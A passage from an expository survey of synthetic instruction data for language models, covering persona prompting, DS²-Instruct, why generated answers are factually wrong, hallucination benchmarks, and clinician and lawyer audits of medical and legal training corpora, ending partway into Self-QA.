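Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, compared two sets of persona-based instructions with two sets written by people. They measured how far a compression program could shrink the text, since repetitive text shrinks more. The persona-based sets shrank by factors of 2.84 and 3.20, and the human ones by 2.58 and 2.47. The persona-based sets were also less diverse on the other four measures. The study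 did not include generated instructions that used no persona, so it does not show that personas are useless.

They also tested how much detail a persona needs. Two large models answered 100 creative-writing prompts using either a short persona, such as "a PR manager", or a detailed one, such as a PR manager with particular knowledge of press releases for influencers. The extra detail did not noticeably change how varied the answers were. For both models, a length limit reduced repetition at least as much as a persona did.

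Varying the persona may also stop producing useful new questions after a point. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (Qin, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used personas to expand about 6,500 mathematics questions to 300,000, but the student's scores stopped improving as the dataset grew. When the generator instead recombined concepts from the same small set of documents, the scores were still rising at 300,000 questions, so new concepts seem to matter more than new personas.

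### DS²-Instruct

The most complete method that uses no documents is *DS²-Instruct* (Xu, Samia and Liu, March 2026), which requires only a task description from the maker. The description for medicine mentions board exam questions and lists areas such as physiology and pharmacology. The generator, Qwen2.5-72B, starts by naming 50 keywords for the task.

The generator then expands the list over 100 rounds. In each round, it is given a random selection of keywords and adds five basic concepts that a learner would need first and five advanced topics that build on them. The list then has at most 1,050 keywords. Next, a search program uses keywords from the list to find passages in a collection of scientific papers, court opinions, Wikipedia articles, programming code and posts from question-and-answer sites. The generator extracts new keywords from these passages. None of these sources is specifically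 medical, so the search may be less useful to a hospital than to a software company.

The generator turns keywords into instructions at six cognitive levels from Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify learning goals. The levels are remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. The generator can combine a single keyword with any level, but it combines pairs of keywords only with the middle four, because those suit questions about how two things are related. With 1,050 keywords, there would be 6,300 combinations of one keyword and a level, and about 2.2 million of two keywords and a level.

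Some of these combinations make poor questions. In one logic example, students must compare "basic set operations" with "verified observation" in building a valid argument. Probably no one would ask that unless an exercise required both terms. A final step removes instructions to which the generator gives inconsistent answers.

For the main test, the researchers used the same generator with every method and produced 6,000 examples per method for each of seven benchmarks. The benchmarks cover finance, medicine, science, logic and mathematics. The domain-aware Self-Instruct used seed questions that people had written for each domain. The averages below are calculated from the seven individual scores, because some of the printed averages do not match them. For example, the paper gives 42.83% for Llama with DS²-Instruct, but the scores average 41.7%.

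| Student | No further training | Domain-aware Self-Instruct | Explore-Instruct | DS²-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.9% | 51.7% | 51.4% | 54.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 23.7% | 25.3% | 41.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.7% | 20.4% | 25.6% | 37.8% |

Answer format probably explains much of the large gains for Llama and Mistral. After training on the Self-Instruct data, Mistral scored 8.2% on GPQA, a science test with four options, where guessing would give 25%. A model can score that far below chance if it often fails to give its answer in the required format. DS²-Instruct includes the format in its task description, so models trained on its examples can learn the format as well as the subject.

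Qwen gives a clearer measure of what the choice of subjects contributes, because it already did reasonably well on most of the tests. With Qwen, DS²-Instruct beat domain-aware Self-Instruct by about 3 points on average, mostly because of gains of about 6.5 points on each of the two mathematics benchmarks. The gain on MedQA, the medical exam, was 2.1 points on 1,273 questions, which could easily be chance. Explore-Instruct did slightly worse than domain-aware Self-Instruct on Qwen, so its earlier advantage does not hold for every student model.

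The verb-noun counts in Xu and colleagues strongly favour their method, but not all the comparisons use similar amounts of text. For competition mathematics they report 1,630 different pairs against 68 for Self-Instruct. Multiplying each figure by the average number of times a pair occurs gives totals of about 10,100 and 540, so they counted far more material for their own method. Their instructions were also three times as long. In finance the totals are similar, at roughly 15,300 and 14,400, and their method still has 5,706 different pairs against 505. This is good evidence that its wording is more varied, at least in finance.

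One of the authors also checked a random sample of 500 pairs of instructions and answers.

| Judged valid or appropriate | Grade-school mathematics | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 96.83% | 92.42% |
| Answer | 91.26% | 94.89% |
| Fit with the domain | 94.91% | 90.87% |

These figures are much better than the 58% of valid answers in the Self-Instruct audit. But the generator was far stronger than GPT-3, the examples had already gone through a filter, and exam questions leave less room for dispute than open tasks. Also, none of the six percentages is a multiple of 0.2, as a simple count out of 500 would require, so they must come from some other count or weighting.

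Even when every prompt named the domain, about 9% of the medical examples did not fit it, which would be nearly 550 in a set of 6,000.

### What choosing a domain does not fix

One could fairly object to calling this a fault in Self-Instruct, because Wang and colleagues wanted a broad range of new kinds of task for a general assistant. Fixing a domain in advance would have defeated that purpose.

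The objection justifies their choice, but it does not help someone who needs to know what the data contains. It is also hard to claim that data is broad without a list to check it against. A general assistant will get questions about medicines too, and its makers would want to know if they had 52 examples or none. Still, the choice of seeds gives more control than the complaint suggests. Wan and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both got a domain-specific dataset out of Self-Instruct by changing the seeds. Data made this way was narrower than the alternatives, but on Qwen it gave about half the improvement that DS²-Instruct did.

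A more serious limit is that naming a domain changes which questions the generator answers without adding to what it knows. In DS²-Instruct, for example, the search step retrieves passages to supply keywords, but the generator does not see those passages when it writes the answers. If it has learned something false about warfarin, better keywords only make it more likely to be given a question that brings out the error. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that gaps in the generator's knowledge can carry over into the data. On GPQA, which requires graduate-level science, their examples raised Qwen's score from 26.32% to 26.35%.

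Li and colleagues used GPT-4 to list subjects because they worried that GPT-3.5 might not handle rare ones well. But they had GPT-3.5 answer the questions on those subjects, because it was faster and they found its answers good enough. Radiology was one of their 126 disciplines, but the trained model still did poorly on it, as it did on American history.

A precise domain can even make the second complaint more pressing for the hospital. Suppose 42% of the answers about medicines are unacceptable, which is the overall rate in the Self-Instruct audit. If a dataset of tens of thousands has 52 examples about medicines, about 22 of them have bad answers. If the hospital specifies the domain and gets 10,000 examples about medicines from the same generator, about 4,200 have bad answers.

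## Why the answers can be factually wrong

An answer is factually accurate if its claims are true. Accuracy is easy to confuse with three other properties. An answer is grounded if a given source text supports its claims, self-consistent if the model keeps giving it when asked the same question again, and fluent if it reads well.

Suppose someone shows a generator a page from a 1970 atlas, which gives Tanzania's capital as Dar es Salaam, and asks ten times what the capital is today. A very poor generator could produce these answers:

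| Answer | Times given | The only property it has |
|---|---|---|
| "Dodoma it capital are." | 1 | Factual accuracy |
| "Capital Dar es Salaam of is." | 1 | Groundedness |
| "Arusha capital the are." | 7 | Self-consistency |
| "The capital of Tanzania is Mwanza." | 1 | Fluency |

Current models nearly always write fluently, so fluency says nothing about the other three.

Even a usually accurate model can be inconsistent. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 easy prompts, grouped into families of four similar ones. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed every time across repeated attempts and related prompts. Occasional random errors would produce much of that drop, since four independent attempts, each with a 97% chance of success, all succeed about 89% of the time. Most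 of the mistakes involved reading images, so text-only data may be less affected.

Theorists sometimes define a fact by its grounding in source documents. *Innovation* (2026) describes an earlier mathematical framework by Kalai and Vempala in which a fact is any statement that those documents can contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it writes a true sentence that is not in Wikipedia.

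### Where the errors come from

The generator in Self-Instruct cannot look facts up. Every worked example in its prompt included an answer, so a model that imitates them will supply one whether or not it has learned the facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to reply only if it knew. The model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Three chatbots also gave three different wrong titles for Kalai's dissertation.

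Language models recall rare facts least reliably. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because many documents mention it, but they are more likely to get a birthday wrong if it appears only in an obituary. A model generating instruction data will probably be less accurate about a drug for a disease with a few hundred patients than about aspirin. Wang and colleagues expected a similar pattern for whole tasks, and warned that Self-Instruct might mostly improve performance on tasks that are common in pretraining text.

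Some instructions can't be followed truthfully because they assume something false. A model could generate the instruction "Explain how antibiotics cure a cold", although antibiotics do not work on the viruses that cause colds. An answer that follows this instruction has to describe a mechanism that doesn't exist. Kalai and colleagues mention a milder case, "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", where the wording implies that one of them is heavier. They suggest that models may fail on such questions because the questions differ from the training text.

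Other instructions, such as "Is the rash below infected?", refer to something the generator cannot see. Self-Instruct's filter would probably miss that one because the question doesn't mention an image. Much stronger generators also write instructions like this. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write questions from published sources for a test of factual knowledge. One question, about which error appears "in the example of super.prop", makes sense only with the programming documentation open. A revision step rewrote that question to stand alone and deleted an ambiguous one about how much copper a mine would produce at a certain price.

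Facts also go out of date, like the salary figure in Alpaca. A generator has no information about events after its training data ends, so an answer can be out of date as soon as it is written. Naming a date or version in the question helps, because the correct answer to a question about version 3.8 of a program stays the same when version 3.9 comes out. How often answers are out of date is hard to say. The questions in *AA-Omniscience* barely test for this, since fewer than 2% of them depend on information first published in 2025, the year of the study. Newer training data only partly solves the problem, because Alpaca has the wrong capital for Tanzania even though the capital had changed decades earlier.

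When the same model writes both the question and the answer, one misconception can shape both. Suppose the model has learned that people with a nosebleed should tilt their head back. It may write "Explain why you should tilt your head back during a nosebleed" and then explain why. The usual medical advice is to lean forward, so that blood does not run down the throat. The wrong answer still fits the question, and asking again will probably produce the same advice, unlike the birthday guesses, which changed each time. Having a second model write the answer helps only if that model rejects the premise.

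Misconceptions like these often come from the training text. Kalai and colleagues treat errors copied from that text as separate from errors caused by guessing, and note that later training removes some of the common misconceptions.

### Why a base model has to guess

Kalai and colleagues proved that a model can be expected to make errors even if all its training text is true. Their proof applies to base models, which have been trained only to predict text.

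The first step shows that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. The argument uses a pile of statements, half of them true ones drawn from the training text and half random false ones. We can use the model to sort the pile by calling a statement true whenever the model would write it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements.

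If k false statements are sorted as valid, the model writes each of them with a probability above 1/|E|, so it writes falsehoods with a probability above k/|E|. Those k statements make up k/(2|E|) of the pile, because half of the pile is false statements. The model's error rate is therefore at least twice the sorting error from these statements.

True statements can also end up on the wrong side. Say they make up a share m of real text. A calibrated model also puts about a share m of its own output below the threshold. The |V| true statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that output, so the rest must be false. Together, the two parts give

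err ≥ 2 × err(sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. In the proof, δ is the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of real text above it. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down.

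The second step applies this to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and "I don't know" also counts as valid. Training on a thousand birthdays does not help a model predict another person's, so it can only guess if that birthday was not in its training data.

To estimate how often that happens, the proof builds on an idea of Alan Turing's. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them are the only one of their species, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Kalai and colleagues call the equivalent share for training data the singleton rate. It is sr = |S|/N, where |S| is the number of questions that appear exactly once with an answer and N is the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

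err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of these are the only mention of that person's birthday, so the singleton rate is 0.2. There are 364 wrong dates for each person, so the second term is 0.0055, and the third is 0.0146. A perfectly calibrated base model will get at least 18.0% of birthday questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20.1% in this case, so the lower bound could not be much higher. With only a million mentions and the same singleton rate, the guaranteed minimum falls to 7.7%. With 10,000 mentions, the bound is negative, so it doesn't limit how low the error rate can be.

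The model may well reproduce birthdays that appeared only once in its training data. The errors come from people whose birthdays never appeared there, and the singletons (birthdays that appeared once) only help to estimate how often questions about those people come up.

The singleton rate is also a share of mentions, not of people. Suppose a tiny training set gives Einstein's birthday 40 times and ten other people's once each. The singleton rate is 10/50, or 20%, even though ten of the eleven people appear only once. The bound assumes that people ask about each birthday as often as the training text mentions it, so most questions would be about Einstein.

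### What the bound does not cover

A model can avoid the bound by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers from a fixed database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never makes an error, but it is badly calibrated in the sense used in the proof, because "I don't know" appears far more often in its output than in real text.

Further training can also make a model less calibrated. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The bound therefore fits the GPT-3 base model used in Self-Instruct better than it fits text-davinci-003 or any current chat model.

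The bound is of little use for true-or-false questions, where |E| is 1 and the second term alone is 2. A separate theorem covers multiple choice. Many medical facts are also not arbitrary, since related drugs often share side effects and a model can sometimes infer one drug's side effects from another's. On the other hand, the proof assumes error-free training text, so real models may do worse than the bound suggests.

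Later training could teach models to abstain, but the usual tests give developers a reason not to. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, which does not match its formula). A model that is 60% sure would then lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should abstain.

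Someone making an instruction dataset can easily find and delete answers that say "I don't know", but confident guesses are harder to find because they look like any other answer.

### How far better generators help

Wang and colleagues got a 10% gain when they used text-davinci-003 to rewrite GPT-3's answers, which is old evidence that a better generator helps. But they report no audit of the rewritten answers, so we don't know how many errors the rewriting removed. It could not have removed them all, because text-davinci-003 used the same inputs, and about a fifth of those did not suit their instructions.

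Better reasoning can remove errors when the question contains all the information needed to answer it, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as a person's birthday. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. The Alpaca example that divided 34 by 5 and got 6.4 also had all the information it needed.

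The *AA-Omniscience* benchmark, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how models handle facts of that second kind. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics, including topics in health and law, and have short, exact answers. Models work without documents or tools, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. The guessing rate, which the firm calls the hallucination rate, is

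i / (i + p + a)

where i is the number of incorrect answers, p the number of partly correct ones and a the number of questions the model declined. It is the share of questions a model answered wrongly among all those it did not get right.

In October 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

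For training data, the share of a model's answers that are wrong is more useful. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so this share can be estimated. The figures for Claude Fable 5.1 come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current edition of the test. The last two columns are calculated from rounded figures and leave out partly correct answers.

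| Model | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 17% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 24% |

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model on that page, but its figures imply a guessing rate of about 69%, even higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's. On 10,000 questions of this difficulty, Argon would give about 4,800 correct answers and 200 wrong ones, and Fable 6,800 correct and 2,200 wrong. A hospital that can always generate more questions might well choose Argon, although it gives fewer correct answers, and discard the questions it declines.

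The error rate in instruction data could be lower or higher than these figures. The firm chose questions that are hard for current models, so ordinary instructions should produce fewer errors. Its grading is also strict. In one example, "1.5" counts as incorrect because the full version number is 1.5.0. But a prompt for generating training data usually asks for an answer without inviting the model to decline, so the same model may guess more often when generating that data.

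Models have learned more facts. In November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy on the benchmark, 39%. The figure is now 68%, on a version from which the firm has removed questions that had become too easy.

Guessing has fallen less steadily. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the guessing rate had dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy had risen only modestly, so most of the drop must have come from giving fewer wrong answers to questions the model still could not get right. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed more often than GPT-6 Astra.

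### Why specialised domains can lag behind

A model that makes fewer errors on average does not necessarily make fewer errors about medicines. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best overall score and led in law, software engineering and the humanities, but Grok 4 led in health and GPT-5.1 led in business. Grok 4 Fast ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models answered more questions correctly but did not consistently guess less.

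Even a separate score for health may be too broad for the hospital. The 6,000 questions cover 42 topics, or about 143 per topic, so a topic score near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries, so the results may not apply to a Tajik school or clinic.

The error rate also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a generator gives wrong answers to 2% of questions about 100 well-known drugs and 30% of questions about 1,900 obscure ones. If 95% of users' questions concern the well-known drugs, the average error rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30%, or 3.4%. The hospital wants its dataset to cover all 2,000 drugs equally, so only 5% of its questions concern the well-known ones, and the same generator gets 28.6% of the answers wrong.

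Suppose a new model halves the errors on the well-known drugs and does no better on the rest. The average error rate for users falls to about 2.5%, but the rate in the hospital's dataset stays above 28%.

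## What professional quality requires beyond correct facts

Even if the hospital removed every false statement from its dataset, a pharmacist might still reject some of the answers, such as the one that gave an accurate dose of paracetamol without a warning about liver disease. Several recent medical studies describe other answers that are true but unacceptable. Most of these studies tested models' advice rather than training data, but similar models write that data.

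### True answers that an expert would reject

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tests medical advice using 100 cases adapted from real ones in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for help. Physicians rated thousands of possible actions by how much good or harm they would do. In a simplified example, the patient has an uncomplicated urinary infection, and a good plan includes a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when to come back. If an answer leaves out that advice, everything in it is still correct, but a patient who gets worse may not know to return.

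Depending on the model, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases had an error that could cause severe harm. More than 80% of these errors were omissions, though that share may be somewhat too high because the automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Adding advice isn't always safer. For example, recommending a needless scan or emergency department visit for a urinary infection counts as inappropriate.

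Sometimes the question leaves out something the answer depends on. Graders using *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, check whether the model asks for the missing information or explains what to do in each case. For example, someone with a small rash and no other symptoms can wait and watch it, but someone who also has trouble breathing needs help immediately. An answer that gives only the first half of that advice is true, but it could harm someone who didn't think to mention their trouble breathing.

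An answer can also be right by luck. If someone describes chest pain in one sentence and a model replies that it is a strained muscle, the model may be correct. A doctor would still reject the answer, because one sentence can't rule out a heart attack. *ClinConsensus* graders also check for the opposite mistake, which is alarming people who have harmless symptoms by dwelling on serious diseases.

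Good advice in one place may be useless in another. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) notes that poorer countries differ substantially in their available tests, essential drugs and common diseases. Copying local doctors only partly solves this. According to *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026), epilepsy prescriptions also reflect what is in stock and what patients can afford, so a model that matches them may learn the effects of these limits as well as medical judgment.

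Following official guidelines is not enough either. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a study of an AI assistant in 16 Kenyan clinics. The assistant's guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, yet 7.8% of encounters included an actively harmful recommendation. If both figures describe the same encounters, at least 6.8% of encounters included advice that matched the guidelines but was harmful. Clinicians at least partly followed the harmful advice in 59% of the encounters where it was given, although a later review found that no patient was harmed as a result.

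### How MeditronFO makes its questions and answers

*MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical training corpus that clinicians helped to design and check. The team, at the Swiss university EPFL, took 195,538 of the corpus's 533,888 questions from public medical datasets and generated the other 338,350 with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b.

| Type of question | What the generator sees | What it writes | Examples in the final corpus |
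|---|---|---|---|
| Exam-style and open questions | Five random questions from the public datasets | One new question and answer | 184,540 |
| Guideline questions | One complete clinical guideline | About ten multiple-choice patient cases | 129,767 |
| Vignettes | Five short patient cases that clinicians wrote to be hard for models | One new case | 24,043 |

The guideline questions draw on 14,192 documents from 16 sources. Just over half come from Drugs.com, and 223 come from the World Health Organization.

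In a separate step, gpt-oss-120b writes the answers that the student learns from, including those to the public questions. It answers each multiple-choice question eight times, and the pipeline drops the question if none of the eight answers matches the expected option (a form of rejection sampling). For the generated questions, gpt-oss-120b also chose the expected option, so the check only tests whether the model agrees with itself. Open questions and vignettes have no expected option, so the pipeline does not check their answers this way, even though these answers most resemble real advice.

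### What the four clinicians changed

Before the final run, four clinicians looked at draft prompts and sample questions and rewrote the prompts. Their experience included humanitarian work, infectious disease, primary care, paediatrics and surgery.

The draft instructed the generator to avoid "controversial, outdated, or unproven treatments". The clinicians narrowed this instruction because the word "outdated" could rule out an older drug that may be the best one available in places with few resources. They also excluded low-quality guideline sources and removed wording that assumed an American setting.

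The final prompts call for more detail about the patient's situation and how the illness developed, including a clear timeline, the place and any travel. This should make fewer cases ambiguous, since a fever has different likely causes in someone who has just returned from a region with malaria.

The draft required both the questions and the answers to be evidence-based, but the clinicians limited this requirement to the answers. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues don't explain why, but patients often ask questions based on mistaken beliefs, and a model trained only on well-founded questions would get little practice at correcting those beliefs.

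Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues call this review essential, but they don't compare data made with the old and new prompts, so the review's effect is unknown. Two of the final prompts still require a question that would be "unconditionally approved by a medical review board", without explaining the professional standard it would have to meet.

### The audit of 60 items

One clinician then checked 60 generated items from an earlier version of the corpus. Two judge models, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma 4 31B, assessed the same items. The last two columns show how many of the clinician's findings each judge also flagged.

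| Clinician's finding | Items out of 60 | Share (95% interval) | Also flagged by Gemini | Also flagged by Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 10 | 16.7% (9–28%) | 9 | 8 |
| Ambiguous question | 10 | 16.7% (9–28%) | 5 | 3 |
| Factual error | 6 | 10.0% (5–20%) | 3 | 3 |
| Unsafe recommendation | 4 | 6.7% (3–16%) | 2 | 2 |
| Hallucination | 4 | 6.7% (3–16%) | 1 | 1 |

An item could have several faults, and a fault did not always lead to rejection. Among the exam-style and open questions, for example, the clinician found seven ambiguous items but rejected only six items in total.

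Only six items had factual errors, so at least four of the ten rejected items had none. Some of those four might have contained hallucinations. But the clinician rejected six exam-style or open questions and found only two factual errors and two hallucinations in that group, so at least two rejected items had neither and would have passed even a perfect fact-check.

After the audit, the team regenerated answers that had been cut off and began dropping multiple-choice items whose answers never reached the expected option. The second repair may also remove some ambiguous questions, since a model is less likely to pick the expected option when several are defensible. Neither repair adds warnings that are missing from the answers.

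### What the judge models caught

Each judge found only three of the six factual errors and one of the four hallucinations. The judges did much better with a broader screen, which removes any item that scores −1 or lower on any of five criteria: clinical soundness, safety, fit with the setting, appropriate confidence, and clarity and completeness.

With Gemini as the judge, the screen removes 9 of the 10 items that the clinician rejected and keeps 33 of the 50 that the clinician accepted. This leaves 34 items and cuts the share of bad ones from 16.7% to 2.9%, but it also discards about a third of the good items (17 of 50). With Gemma as the judge, the screen is less strict. It keeps 41 items, of which 39 are good, and discards 11 good ones.

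The screen can catch a bad item without identifying what is wrong with it, because a low score on any criterion is enough to remove it. Gemini removed 26 items, including nine of the ten bad ones, while removing 26 at random would have caught only about four. But ten bad items is a very small sample, so this result is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

Losing a third of the good items may not matter much, since it is easy to generate more, but it would matter if the screen mostly removed one kind of item. If Gemini tended to mark down older treatments, for instance, the screen would undo part of the clinicians' work on the prompts. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues don't describe the 17 good items that the screen removed.

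They later ran both judges on 200 random examples from each part of the repaired corpus. When the results are weighted by the size of each part, the same rule flagged 12.2% of examples with Gemini and 9.7% with Gemma. It had flagged 43% and 32% in the 60-item audit, so the data probably improved, although only the later figures include questions from the public datasets.

The judges' ratings differed most clearly on the vignettes. Gemini flagged 24% of them and rated 14% unsafe, while Gemma flagged 9% and rated 6.5% unsafe. No clinician checked these examples, so it is unclear which judge is more accurate. The team left filtering out the flagged examples to future work.

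### How far clinicians agree

A different clinician might have rejected a different ten items. The vignettes were patterned on difficult cases from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians also compare pairs of model answers. When two clinicians compared the same pair, kappa for their agreement on which answer was safer was only 0.306. Kappa was 0.398 for appropriate confidence, 0.509 for clinical soundness and 0.615 for fit with the setting.

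These figures come only from pairs where the clinicians agreed on which answer was better overall. Across all 1,325 pairs that at least two clinicians reviewed, the kappa for agreement on the better answer was 0.223. The 0.306 for safety might therefore have been lower still if the disputed pairs had been included.

Doctors may still be able to recognise dangerous advice. If both answers are reasonably safe, choosing the safer one may be close to arbitrary. Wu and colleagues asked a more concrete question. They had three physicians rate, from 1 to 9, whether a particular action would do a particular patient more good than harm. For appropriate and inappropriate actions, all three ratings fell within two points of each other 95.5% of the time. That is a fairly loose definition of agreement, but the result suggests that experts agree more when they judge one specific action at a time.

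*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examines why physicians disagree when they grade a model's answers. In HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark, two to five physicians judged whether an answer met a written criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases. Differences between strict and lenient physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed on borderline ones.

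Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. This supports the MeditronFO clinicians' request for more detail in the questions. But missing context and unclear wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it would remain even with clearer questions.

### Audits in law and finance

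At least one team has had lawyers audit synthetic training data. For *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering*, Hu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4-turbo to build about 16,000 examples on Chinese law. Most of the questions came from an existing dataset, and GPT-4-turbo wrote the rest from specific legal provisions. Three lawyers checked 100 of the examples. They marked an example as low-quality if it cited the wrong provisions, but also if it gave unhelpful advice or had no practical use, even when its facts were correct.

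Fewer than 4% of the examples failed. If three out of 100 failed, the 95% interval is about 1% to 8.5%, which is lower than MeditronFO's 9% to 28%. The gap could be because GPT-4-turbo had the text of real statutes to work from and most of the questions came from real situations. The lawyers may also have been more lenient. Hu and colleagues don't report how many examples failed each test or how often the lawyers agreed.

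Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) report a much stricter review in *Asking For An Old Friend*. They used Gemini 3 Pro to write 697 questions about changes in German law, and two senior law students and a lawyer accepted only 312. The questions were for a test set rather than training data, and most of the main reasons for rejection did not involve a wrong answer. Some questions combined several separate issues. Others had the same answer under the old and new law, so they could not show whether a model knew about the change, though they could still be good training examples.

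Finance seems to have no published audit of this kind. *Constructing Synthetic Instruction Datasets for Improving Reasoning in Domain-Specific LLMs* (Okochi, Sim and Okada, 2026) presents 1.44 million examples, mainly for Japanese finance, and used gpt-oss-120b both to write them and to filter out the poor ones. The paper describes no review by finance professionals. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) used a judge model to score examples on accuracy, completeness and other qualities.

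*Fin-RATE* (2026), a set of test questions about company filings, may be the closest thing to an expert audit. Two models checked the questions, and then human reviewers confirmed each one. The reviewers tested for groundedness, meaning that answers stuck to what the filings disclosed. An answer that told a retiree to put all their savings into one company could pass that test by citing the company's filings accurately, but no responsible adviser would give that advice.

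### Whether experts can review enough

Checking everything by hand is impractical. At three minutes per question-answer pair, one clinician would need about 17,000 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work, to check the 338,350 generated questions in MeditronFO and their answers. Wu and colleagues similarly call case-by-case human oversight of AI advice in patient care "neither scalable nor cognitively sustainable".

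But experts can improve a large dataset without reading all of it. When the four clinicians changed a sentence in a prompt, the change could affect every example generated from it. A small audit can also reveal a fault that a program can then find throughout the dataset. *X-Coder* (2026) checked 150 generated programming tasks by hand and found that 12.7% had wrong expected results in their tests. Of these errors, 94% came from tests with empty expected outputs, which a simple rule removed from the whole corpus.

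A missing warning is harder to find this way, because nothing in the text shows where it should have been. An expert would first have to write down what a complete answer contains. A pharmacist who spent 15 minutes on each of the hospital's 2,000 drugs could list the essential warnings in about 500 hours. A judge model could then compare each answer with the list for that drug, which is a narrower task than deciding whether the answer is safe.

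Estimating the overall rejection rate takes even less time. Reviewing 600 random items would take 30 hours and give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points around a rate of 16.7%. A second clinician could mark some of the same items to show how much the result depends on who marks them.

Random samples are much worse at finding rare dangers. If one answer in 1,000 contained advice that could kill someone, a sample of 600 would have a 45% chance of including at least one such answer, while the full set of 338,350 would contain about 340. Reviewers can improve their chances by focusing on the riskiest subjects, such as children's doses or drug interactions, but they have to know in advance which subjects those are.

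## Writing questions and answers from source documents

Hospitals already have texts that experts have checked, such as drug leaflets and treatment guidelines. A hospital could give these texts to a generator and have it write questions about them, then answer the questions from the same texts. This addresses both complaints, because the hospital sets the domain by choosing the documents, and the generator can take facts about medicines from them instead of relying on what it learned in training. Zhang and Yang proposed this method in 2023 as Self-QA, and MeditronFO made its guideline questions this way.

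### The three stages of Self-QA

In the first stage, the generator receives a document and a request for ten questions about it that are as varied as possible. The questions can be factual or can require understanding or evaluating the content. The student will later see them without the document, so the prompt includes instructions to assume that nobody has the document and to avoid words like "this" and "these". Cleaned web pages and books can be used directly, but tables first have to be turned into text, for example by filling the slots in a template.

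In the second stage, the generator receives the document again with one of the questions and writes an answer. Zhang and Yang treat this as reading comprehension and describe it with a formula, which written out in full is

P(A | K, Q) = P(A₁ | K, Q) × P(A₂ | A₁, K, Q) × P(A₃ | A₁, A₂, K, Q) × …

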